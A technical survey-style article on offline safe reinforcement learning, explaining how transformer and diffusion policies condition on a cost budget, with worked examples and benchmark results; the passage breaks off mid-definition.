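# Policies conditioned on a cost budget in offline safe reinforcement learning: transformers and diffusion planners

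## The problem: learning from fixed data to stay within a cost budget

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical feedback called the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts or weighs unwanted events, and limits its total. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act in the real environment until training is over. In most of this work, the researcher fixes the cost limit before training. A smaller group of methods, which has grown since 2023, makes the limit an input, so a user can change the cost budget without retraining the system.

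### Reward, cost and the budget

At each step t of an episode, a program called the agent observes a state sₜ, such as the position and speed of a robot, and takes an action aₜ, such as a force on its joints. The environment returns a reward rₜ, a cost cₜ that is never negative, and the next state. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory τ is the record of one episode. Its return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, and its total cost C(τ) is the sum of its costs.

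Cost is often a count of violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated tasks in which a walking robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it exceeds a speed limit, and a navigating robot incurs a cost of 1 for each kind of violation it commits at a step. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so the walking robot may exceed the speed limit on an average of up to 25 steps per episode.

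A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution of starting states. Eitan Altman wrote the standard book on the subject, which, in the description of its publisher Routledge, treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. With a cost budget κ, the task is to find the policy that solves

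maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both state the problem in this form. Other papers write d, b or l for κ and speak of a threshold or a cost limit. Some also discount costs that come later in the episode, which changes the sums but leaves the structure alone.

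### A limit on the average and a limit on every episode

The constraint above limits only the average cost across episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth has an average cost of 10, so it meets a budget of 10 even though one episode in ten incurs ten times that amount.

A trained policy can meet its cost budget on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested nine pairings of a standard algorithm with a navigation task, using a budget of 25. They measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value at risk, and found that it was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine pairings also exceeded the budget on average. The ninth had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the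 results are not direct evidence about offline methods.

The stricter constraint requires C(τ) ≤ κ in every episode, with probability one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list both this and the average form among seven common formulations. They attribute the average form's popularity to its mathematical convenience, because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward and an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to satisfy the per-episode constraint and describes it as much stronger than a limit on the average cost or on the cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

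*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right stops both. If damage in each episode is limited to 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. If only the average is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Average damage and average reward are still 5, but about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, because the chance of six or more left moves is (5/6)⁶, or 0.33.

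Most methods that take a budget as input try to keep the average cost within it. An early exception is *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a diffusion planner and defines the constraint for every trajectory, because a single violation can be catastrophic in some uses. Even the average is hard to check. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that calculating it exactly would take infinitely many episodes, so experimenters have to estimate it from a finite sample. If the costly episodes of the policy above occur at random, a test of 20 episodes will miss all of them about 12% of the time and give an average cost of zero.

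### Why the data are fixed and the budget is not

Ordinary reinforcement learning alternates between acting and improving the policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or health care, where an untrained policy's mistakes could hurt people. Safety constraints do not remove the difficulty, because most safe methods are designed to be safe only after training. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway with narrow lanes and anchorage zones. A learning program cannot be allowed to experiment there, but the traffic leaves extensive records of positions, speeds and headings.

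Offline learning uses only such records. The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behavior policy, and the learner may know nothing about it beyond the records. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of offline learning to limited coverage and to the mismatch between the recorded behavior and the behavior to be learned. An agent that never tests an action cannot discover that its estimate of the action's cost is wrong.

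Early offline safe methods mostly solved the CMDP for one value of κ. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the constrained problem into the single objective

E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − κ).

The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of cost. Training raises λ while the estimated cost is above κ and lowers it otherwise, so the finished policy suits one value of λ and therefore one budget. According to Liu and colleagues, changing κ during training can make λ unstable and the learning diverge, so each new budget needs a new training run. The same is true of methods with a conservative critic, a cost estimator that is deliberately pessimistic about actions missing from the data. Fixed data also make λ easy to get wrong. Overestimating all rewards by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of policies, but cost estimates are compared with a fixed budget, so a small underestimate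 makes the policy unsafe and a small overestimate makes it too cautious.

Budgets change in practice. Lin and colleagues mention advertisers who each set their own spending limit in real time, and road conditions that alter the speed and distance a car should keep. One could train a separate policy for each of a range of budgets, but covering the range closely takes many training runs, and training fewer policies leaves gaps between budgets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a budget may change in the middle of an episode, when retraining is not possible.

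A conditioned policy avoids the grid by taking the cost budget κ as an input alongside the state, so π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, κ). It often takes a desired return as an input too. Giving such a policy a new budget without further training is called a zero-shot budget change.

### Return-to-go and cost-to-go

Many conditioned policies receive the desired outcome as two running totals. The return-to-go at step t is the total reward from that step onward, and the cost-to-go is the total cost from that step onward. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a return-to-go of 80 and a cost-to-go of 10 mean that the policy should obtain 80 units of reward at a cost of at most 10.

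These totals have a different origin in training and in use. In training, the whole episode is already on record, and a program computes each cost-to-go by adding up the costs from that step to the end. In use, the future is unknown. The user supplies the budget as the first cost-to-go, and after each step the program subtracts the cost that has just occurred. For an episode of four steps with costs 0, 1, 0 and 2, and a run-time budget of 5, the two procedures give:

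| Step | Cost at this step | Cost-to-go in training | Cost-to-go in use, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After the end | – | 0 | 2 (unspent) |

The training column always ends at zero because it is calculated from the costs that were recorded. The column for use starts from a target, and subtracting costs from that target does not ensure that the policy meets it. An episode can end with budget left over, as here, or exceed the budget and push the count below zero, a value that never appears in the recorded trajectories because costs are never negative. Randomness adds another problem. Brahmanage and Kumar note that tracking the exact remaining budget can enforce the limit in a deterministic environment but not in a random one, where the same action may incur a low or high cost.

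### Requested cost and realized cost

The requested cost, which the policy receives at the start, can differ from the realized cost, which it incurs on average. The budget gap is the realized cost minus the requested cost. A positive gap means the policy violated the budget, and a strongly negative gap means it was needlessly cautious.

Published results more often give the normalized cost, which is realized cost divided by the budget. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the field's common test collection, DSRL, and count a policy as safe when this ratio is at most 1. (They add a small constant above and below the line so that a budget of zero does not cause a division by zero.)

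The two measures can give different impressions of the same behavior. A realized cost of 14 under a budget of 10 and a realized cost of 44 under a budget of 40 both give a gap of +4, but the normalized cost is 1.4 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. A policy that incurs a cost of 4 under a budget of 40 has a gap of −36 and a normalized cost of 0.1, so it counts as safe. If it also incurs a cost of 4 under budgets of 10 and 20, it counts as safe in all three tests even though the budget has no influence on it. Determining whether a policy responds to its budget, and doesn't just stay below it, therefore requires results at several budgets.

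### Transformers and diffusion models

Most conditioned policies use one of two kinds of neural network. The first is the causal transformer, the design behind language models, which *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied to recorded trajectories. Each step of an episode becomes three tokens, or units of input: the return-to-go, the state and the action. A cost budget adds a fourth, the cost-to-go. The network turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of attention layers. In each layer, a token's new list is a weighted average of information from the tokens in the sequence, with larger weights for closer matches. A causal mask restricts this average to the token itself and those before it, so predictions cannot use later tokens. The network predicts the action from the output at each state token, and training reduces the difference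 between that prediction and the recorded action. In use, the program enters the targets and the current state, executes the predicted action, lowers the targets by the reward and cost received, appends the new tokens and repeats. Only the last K steps fit into the input; K was 30 in most of the tests on Atari video games. The network thus learns to imitate what people or programs did before a given outcome when a user requests that outcome.

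A diffusion model generates a whole stretch of trajectory at once. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) arranges states and actions in a table with one column per time step. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a recorded table x, giving √ᾱ·x + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The network learns to estimate ε from the mixture. To make a plan, the program starts from a table of pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of many passes, until a plausible trajectory remains. After every pass, it writes the agent's current state into the first column so that the plan starts from there. The agent carries out the first action, then plans again from scratch. Because the model generates all the steps together, errors do not build up from one step to the next as they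 can in a model that predicts one step at a time. On its own, the model imitates the dataset's good and bad episodes alike, so it needs guidance to take a budget into account. In classifier guidance, the gradient of a separate predictor of return or cost slightly adjusts the table at each pass. In classifier-free guidance, the denoising network itself takes the desired outcome as an input, and the program amplifies the difference between the network's estimates with and without that input.

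## 2021–2022: policies that are asked for a return, and when they deliver it

Most offline methods before 2021 learned a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Training uses dynamic programming, which sets the estimate for one step to the reward at that step plus the estimate for the best action at the next step. Because each estimate depends on others, errors can compound, and an offline program cannot correct them by acting in its environment. Return-conditioned policies have no value function. They learn to predict the recorded action from the state and the total reward that followed, called the return, and a user then asks for a high return. Jürgen Schmidhuber and others proposed this in 2019 for programs that could still act in their environment. Decision Transformer applied it to fixed datasets in 2021.

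### Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shortest-path problem on a small graph. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 for every step elsewhere, so shorter routes have higher returns. The training data are only random walks. Some walks happen to take the quickest route from a node to the goal, and these have the highest return-to-go at that node. When the user requests the highest possible return at each node, the trained network combines moves from these walks into a shortest path.

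Training looks for the policy π that minimizes

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ),

summed over every step of every recorded episode. Here zₜ is the return-to-go, and sₜ stands for the current state plus as much history as the network can see. (For continuous actions, such as forces on a joint, squared error replaces the logarithm.) Nothing in this objective favors a high return. The return is only a label, and the policy's behavior depends on which label the user supplies and what the dataset contains under it.

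Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated running and hopping robots from D4RL, a standard offline learning collection in which an expert policy scores 100. Chen and colleagues listed 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a value-based method that deliberately keeps its estimates low. A year later, Janner and colleagues listed 77.6 for the same method, so Decision Transformer's lead on these tasks was uncertain. Its advantage was clearer where rewards came late. In one puzzle, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%.

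It is less clear how much of this comes from the return input. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the tenth of the data with the highest episode returns. Across a set of robot tasks, this scored 56.7 on average, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. On the video game Breakout, where they used only 1% of the available data, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and imitating the best tenth scored 28.5. Conditioning seems to help most when data are scarce, because the network can also learn from mediocre episodes. The transformer itself may matter less. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small ordinary network that takes only the current state and a desired return matches Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL robot tasks. That network comes from *RvS* (2021), which treats the requested return as one kind of outcome; another is a place to reach.

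The experiment most relevant to setting a budget is one in which Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and on two of the robots. In the game Seaquest, the policy even responded to requests above the best return in the dataset. Importantly, all of these environments are deterministic or close to it.

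### Diffuser and Decision Diffuser

Diffuser, the diffusion planner of Janner and colleagues, applies a preference to whole trajectories. It draws plans from

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ),

where p(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under a model of the dataset and h(τ) expresses what the user wants. For reward, h(τ) is the exponential of the return, so if two trajectories are equally plausible and one earns one more unit of reward, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Exact sampling from p̃ is not feasible, so Diffuser approximates it by classifier guidance with a predictor of return. The user of Diffuser doesn't name a return at all, but only pushes toward more reward and chooses how hard to push.

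The trajectory model p(τ) contains no reward, so changing h(τ) sets a new task without retraining. Janner and colleagues used a single trained model for three block-stacking tasks. It scored 58.7 out of 100 for building a tower freely, 45.6 for building it in a given order, and 58.9 for rearranging blocks. Two value-based methods scored zero on the last two tasks.

Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance, which makes the request an input to the model again. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, denoise only the sequence of states. A second network then works out which action leads from one state to the next, because joint forces change too abruptly for a diffusion model to predict well. In training, each trajectory carries its return as a label, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the program blanks out the label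 a quarter of the time so that the network also learns to estimate the noise ε without one. The guided estimate is

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω · [ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)].

Here x is the noisy plan, y is the requested return and ∅ is the blank label. With ω = 1 this is the ordinary conditioned model. Ajay and colleagues set ω between 1.2 and 1.8, which exaggerates the effect of the label, and always requested the maximum return, 1. Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine D4RL datasets, against 75.3 for Diffuser and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. It was slow, taking 1.26 seconds to compute each action, but starting from the previous plan cut this to 0.48 seconds without lowering the score.

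Ajay and colleagues also conditioned on constraints. They trained a model on paths that each ended either inside a large circle or outside a small one. Adding the guidance terms for the two constraints produced paths that ended in the ring between the circles 91.3% of the time. These constraints are yes-or-no labels, whereas a cost budget is a number that the agent uses up over the episode. Neither diffusion model tracked such a budget, and nor did Decision Transformer.

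### The ideal conditioned policy

With unlimited data and a perfect network, prediction training recovers the true frequencies in the dataset. The conditioned policy then chooses action a in state s as often as a occurs among recorded visits to s that ended with outcome z. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to show what this amounts to. Let β be the behavior policy and P_β the probabilities it produces. The chance of seeing both a and z from state s can be written in two ways:

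P_β(a | s, z) · P_β(z | s) = β(a | s) · P_β(z | s, a).

Dividing by P_β(z | s) gives the ideal policy:

π(a | s, z) = β(a | s) · P_β(z | s, a) / P_β(z | s).

The policy multiplies the behavior policy's probability of each action by a ratio. The ratio is above 1 if the outcome follows that action more often than it follows the state overall. An action that the behavior policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever outcome the user requests. The term P_β(z | s, a) is the probability of the outcome if the behavior policy, with its mistakes, chooses every later action.

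The same rule holds for whole trajectories, with p(τ | y) proportional to p(τ) · P(y | τ). Diffuser's h(τ) takes the place of P(y | τ), and Decision Diffuser's ω acts roughly like an exponent on P(y | τ). In every version, the weight depends on how often an outcome accompanies a choice, with no separate term for how good the choice is on average.

### A bound on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far this ideal policy can fall short of the requested return. Their theorem takes episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and makes three assumptions:

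- From every starting state, the behavior policy achieves exactly the requested return with probability at least α.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε.
- The program lowers the requested return by each reward received, as Decision Transformer does.

Then

requested return − expected return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

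In a fully deterministic environment ε is zero, so the policy delivers at least the requested return, provided the dataset contains it. In other environments the shortfall can grow with the square of the episode length, because a surprise can happen at any of H steps and each one can reduce the return by up to H. The factor 1/α comes from the division by P_β(z | s) in the formula above. If the requested outcome is rare, even a small probability of getting it by accident has a large effect on the weights.

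The guarantee weakens quickly as the requested return becomes rarer in the data or episodes get longer. With ten steps per episode, one surprise per thousand steps and the requested return found in a tenth of episodes, the bound is 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a maximum return of 10. If only one episode in a hundred has the requested return, the bound is 10.2 and rules out nothing. With episodes of 1,000 steps and the requested return in a tenth of them, the bound is informative only if surprises occur less than once in about 12,000 steps.

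Policies may do much better in practice than a worst-case bound, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give small examples in which conditioning on return does fail. In one, a safe action always returns 0.99, a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the behavior policy picks each half the time. Only the gamble can return 1, so a policy asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.01. Requesting 0.99 solves this problem, but in another example no request works. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.99, but the behavior policy takes it only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time it takes a bad action, which returns 1 with probability 0.01. Episodes with a return of 1 come equally often from both actions, so a policy asked for 1 chooses the good one only half the time and averages 0.5.

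Even in a deterministic environment, a policy conditioned on a return may not deliver it if the dataset is finite. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with H steps in which the better of two routes stands out only among episodes with a return above H/2. Such episodes occur with probability at most 10 to the power −H/2, which is at most one in ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming requires only that each individual step appear somewhere in the data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) have since extended this analysis to return and cost together.

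### Counting on luck

An example with costs shows the trouble with random environments. Suppose the behavior policy chooses two actions equally often. Action A always costs 5. Action B costs 0 or 20 with equal chance, so its mean cost is 10. Someone who wants low costs should choose A.

A request for a cost of 0 has the opposite effect. A never costs 0, and B does half the time, so all the recorded episodes with a cost of 0 contain B. The formula gives

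π(B | cost 0) = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.

The policy always chooses B, the gamble, and its mean cost is 10. Requesting a cost of at most 5 would be more sensible. All A episodes and half of the B episodes meet this condition, or three quarters of the data. Among these episodes, the probability of B is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1/3, so the policy's mean cost is (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 10) = 6.67.

| Request | Chance of choosing B | Mean realized cost | Budget gap |
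|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 1 | 10 | +10 |
| At most 5 | 1/3 | 6.67 | +1.67 |
| Exactly 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Exactly 20 | 1 | 10 | −10 |

Lowering the requested cost limit from 5 to 0 doubles the realized cost. With a limit of 5, one episode in six still has a cost of 20. More data would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, made this argument about returns. In their gambling task, one of three actions always gives a return of 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The behavior policy picks all three equally often, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 are lucky gambles. A policy that imitates the episodes with a return of 1 averages −0.17, although the first action guarantees 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general pattern, in which conditioning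 on a high return favors actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average. Conditioning on a low cost favors actions with a favorable lower tail.

Paster and colleagues also proved that a conditioned policy reliably achieves an outcome if and only if knowing that outcome in advance would not change the probabilities of the next state, given the history so far. Action B fails this test because the chance of escaping without cost is one half before the draw, but one among episodes known to have cost 0.

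Their remedy, ESPER, relabels each recorded trajectory with a new return and leaves its states and actions unchanged. One network sorts trajectories into groups, and a second uses the group label to help predict the next state. The first network learns to make its labels useless for that prediction but informative about the agent's actions, so that the groups reflect what the agent did and not chance. Each trajectory's return is then replaced with the average for its group. In the cost example, ideal groups would give every A episode a cost of 5 and every B episode a cost of 10. A request for 5 would select A, and a request for 0 would correctly match nothing in the dataset, since no policy can average 0.

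In the gambling task, ESPER and conservative Q-learning both reached the maximum score of 1, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with its best target return. In a version of the puzzle game 2048 that gives a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile, ESPER scored 0.81, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and Decision Transformer 0.57. Training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve Decision Transformer. However, ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and it trains two networks against each other, a process that is sensitive to settings.

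Diffusion planners are vulnerable to the same problem. Ajay and colleagues had a simulated gripper push a block to a target and replaced some of its actions with random ones. Without random actions, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7% of the time and conservative Q-learning 73.2%. With 15% random actions, they succeeded 41.3% and 42.2% of the time. Random actions make the task harder for any method, so luck can't explain all of Decision Diffuser's drop, but it also lost its advantage over conservative Q-learning.

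*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch between the condition and how people judge the result. When the two agree, conditioning cautiously improves on the behavior policy, and the risk is that it changes too little. The cost example fits this account. If the aim is to keep each episode's cost at or below 5, conditioning on "at most 5" raises the success rate from the behavior policy's 75% to 83%, but always choosing A would raise it to 100%. If the aim is a low average cost, as in most work on budgets, a request for exactly 0 does not match it.

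### Why conditioning struggles to stitch

Stitching means combining good parts of different recorded trajectories into behavior better than any one of them. Suppose a dataset contains two kinds of trip through the same junction. The first has a cost of 0 before the junction and 10 after it, while the second has a cost of 10 before and 0 after. Every recorded trip has a total cost of 10, but a driver who followed the first kind of trip up to the junction and the second kind after it would have a total cost of 0.

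Dynamic programming finds the free route because it learns from the second kind of trip that the junction has a free exit, and passes that information back to the start. A conditioned policy can't do this, because its labels are totals for whole recorded trips. No trip from the start has a cost-to-go of 0, so the policy has no examples to imitate when asked for 0. When asked for 10, it may take the free first half, but it then reaches the junction with a cost-to-go of 10 and imitates the trips that incurred 10 from there, so it meets its budget exactly but can't meet a lower one.

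Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove the same point for returns with a two-step, three-state task in which the failure persists even with unlimited data. They also tested whether neural networks could avoid this failure by generalizing. In a simulated maze, some recorded paths ran from the start to a midpoint and others from elsewhere to the goal. The small network from *RvS*, which uses only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer, which also uses the history, failed completely; every recorded path with that history continued away from the goal. When they added paths that led from the start in a useless direction, the *RvS* network failed too. They concluded that it had succeeded earlier by copying the usual behavior until it reached useful data, and that the requested return had not produced the stitching.

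Diffusion planners have shown more promise at stitching. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it produced V-shaped ones by joining two where they crossed. Ajay and colleagues gave Decision Diffuser 500 paths from A to B and 500 from B to C, and it planned routes from A to C. Each denoising pass in Diffuser compares only nearby steps, so a route can look plausible if each short stretch resembles something in the data. A perfect model of the recorded trajectories would give such a route zero probability, so the ability comes from how the network generalizes, not from conditioning. Both demonstrations are illustrations on simple mazes with no cost limit. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformer, and several later methods add value estimates to conditioned policies to overcome it.

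## Early 2023: the first transformers that take a cost budget

Giving Decision Transformer a cost budget takes only one more token per step, but choosing which return and cost to request is harder. The two can conflict, because the episodes with the highest returns often also have the highest costs. Two groups published solutions within a month of each other. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2023) has the network select a return to suit the budget and uses a second network to reject actions it estimates to be too costly. *Constrained Decision Transformer* (CDT; Liu and colleagues, February 2023) lets the user set both numbers and adds training examples that teach the network to prioritize the budget over the return.

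### How SaFormer chooses an action

Each step in SaFormer's input has five tokens: the cost limit, the cost-to-go, the return-to-go, the state and the action. When the policy runs, both cost tokens start at the budget. The cost limit stays fixed throughout the episode, while the cost-to-go falls by each cost incurred. The difference between them is the total cost so far, which the network could not otherwise compute once the early steps have dropped out of its 20-step input.

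At every step, the program generates candidates in two stages and then checks them:

1. The first network, the actor, predicts which returns-to-go are plausible, given the two cost tokens and the recent steps. Its prediction is a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and the program draws 128 return targets from it.
2. For each target, the actor predicts a Gaussian distribution of actions in the current state, and the program draws an action.
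3. A second network, the critic, predicts the total cost that will follow each candidate action. The program rejects every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget.
4. The program executes the remaining action with the highest return target. If no candidate passes, it draws a new batch.

Suppose 10 units of the budget remain and there are three candidates. The first has a return target of 90 and a predicted cost of 14, the second has 75 and 9, and the third has 60 and 4. The program rejects the first and executes the second. The user has set only the budget, so it can't conflict with a requested return.

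The actor learns by imitation, as Decision Transformer does. In training, the cost limit token holds the total cost of the recorded episode, so the actor learns to match that total. The critic's check requires only that the cost stay within the budget. The actor also learns to predict the cost-to-go. Zhang and colleagues expected this to help because successive values differ by the cost of the step between them, so the network has to learn which situations are costly.

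The critic learns by minimizing, over the steps in its input,

(ζₜ − Cₜ)² + 0.25 · max(0, ζₜ − ζₜ₋₁),

where Cₜ is the recorded cost-to-go and ζₜ is the critic's prediction. The second term penalizes a prediction that rises from one step to the next, which the true cost-to-go never does.

This training involves no dynamic programming. The critic estimates the average cost that followed similar states and actions in the dataset, where the behavior policy chose all the later actions. SaFormer may choose different ones, which would make the estimate too high or too low. Picking the highest return target among the candidates that pass probably favors underestimates. If high returns usually come with high costs, a low predicted cost is more likely to be wrong when the return target is high.

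Later methods use similar filters. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also samples several actions under different return and cost targets and applies the user's cost limit at run time.

### SaFormer's tests with torque budgets

Zhang and colleagues used nine D4RL datasets, three for each of the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The policies that produced the data did not account for safety, so the researchers later defined the cost as the total torque applied to the joints, which a user might limit to make the motors last longer. They considered this more realistic than mixing data from safe and unsafe policies, because someone who already had a safe policy for collecting data would have less need of offline learning.

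The first comparison used HalfCheetah, with a budget of 4,300 for the whole episode on two datasets and 4,490 on the third. SaFormer met all three budgets, with realized costs 3 to 10 units below them. Two value-based methods with a fixed budget, BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ, exceeded all three by 40 to 169 units. These margins are small relative to the budgets. Even Decision Transformer, which had no information about the budget, exceeded it by only 1% to 4%. CPQ did better when later costs counted for less than earlier ones. It earned more reward than SaFormer on all three datasets, though it exceeded a budget of 400 by 1 unit on one and by 10 on another.

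Zhang and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they gave SaFormer several budgets without retraining it. The budgets were the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the episode costs in each dataset. They highlighted HalfCheetah, where SaFormer met 11 of 12 budgets. In the full results, it also met 10 of 12 on Hopper but only 5 of 12 on Walker2d, or 26 of 36 overall. It met the median budget on all nine datasets and the 10th-percentile budget on four.

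| Dataset | 10th-percentile budget | Realized cost | Median budget | Realized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 4,201 | 4,181 | 4,266 | 4,229 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 3,928 | 4,203 | 4,493 | 4,412 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 546 | 535 | 856 | 733 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 35 | 50 | 268 | 260 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1,877 | 3,039 | 3,839 | 3,384 |

The realized cost rises with the budget in every row, but sometimes only slightly. On the Walker2d dataset, doubling the budget raises the realized cost by 11%. At the lower budget, the realized cost exceeds the budget by 1,162, a normalized cost of 1.62.

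Zhang and colleagues suggest that the replay datasets are too small, since the one for HalfCheetah has 202 episodes, while the medium and expert datasets have more than 1,000. That can't explain the Walker2d failures on the medium dataset. The choice of cost may also contribute, because episodes of Walker2d and Hopper end when the robot falls, so a low total torque can mean a short episode. On Hopper's medium-replay data, SaFormer met a budget of 90 with a return of 71, while Decision Transformer's return was 905. A robot with a return that low has probably fallen early, which reduces total torque but isn't what the user wanted.

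SaFormer relied mostly on its critic to stay within budget. In tests at the 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles, it exceeded 5 of 27 budgets with the critic and 22 of 27 without it. The actor alone also responded weakly to changes in the budget. On Hopper's medium-replay data, raising the budget from 90 to 268 increased the realized cost from 241 to 291 without the critic, and from 90 to 260 with it. SaFormer also sometimes exceeded the budget when the batch of candidates was small.

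SaFormer could not keep to budgets below any cost in its data. Zhang and colleagues removed all episodes that cost less than 3,928 from HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and then requested costs from 3,700 to 3,900. The realized costs ranged from 4,046 to 4,164, which is 264 to 346 units over budget. They then ran the policy in the simulator, requesting a cost 5% lower each time. They labeled each new episode with its actual cost, added it to the dataset and trained the networks further. After 200 new episodes, SaFormer met all five of these budgets and the four higher ones from the earlier sweep, with a realized cost of 3,656 for a request of 3,700. This further training is no longer offline learning or a zero-shot budget change, and its early episodes are likely to exceed the user's target budget.

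### CDT's inputs and its random actions

CDT has no critic, and it doesn't choose its own return target. Its input is the return-to-go, cost-to-go, state and action for each of the last 10 steps. The usual method subtracts each step's reward and cost from the two targets, so both must be observed immediately after every step. Liu and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation. *CORMA* (2026) still calls this arrangement traditional and builds on it.

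Decision Transformer outputs one action for a given input. CDT outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the program draws the action from it. Training minimizes

−log π(a | o) − λ H[π(· | o)],

averaged over the dataset. Here o is the input sequence and a is the recorded action. H is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more actions, and λ sets how much this counts. (It has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier of the same name.) The first term rewards imitation, and the second keeps the network from becoming too certain of a single action.

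Liu and colleagues conjecture that stochastic policies are safer because they limit the damage from a wrong prediction about an action missing from the data. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The first two have zero cost and appear in the dataset. The third has a cost of 10 but doesn't appear, so the network wrongly extrapolates that it is safe as well as the most rewarding. A deterministic policy always takes the third action, for an expected cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards takes it half the time, for an expected cost of 5. That is still a serious error, and the same randomness would have lost reward if the third action had been safe.

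### The reward frontier and ε-reducibility

Whether a return and a cost are compatible depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues describe this with three functions, which a toy dataset of four trajectories can illustrate:

| Trajectory | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60 |
| B | 7 | 80 |
| C | 10 | 75 |
| D | 30 | 110 |

The reward frontier RF(κ) is the highest return among trajectories whose cost is exactly κ. For κ = 10, it is 75, from trajectory C. The Pareto frontier PF(κ) is the highest return among trajectories whose cost is κ or less. For κ = 10, it is 80, from B. The inverse Pareto frontier IPF(κ) is the highest return among trajectories whose cost is κ or more. For κ = 10, it is 110, from D.

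A dataset is ε-reducible for a budget κ if

PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε.

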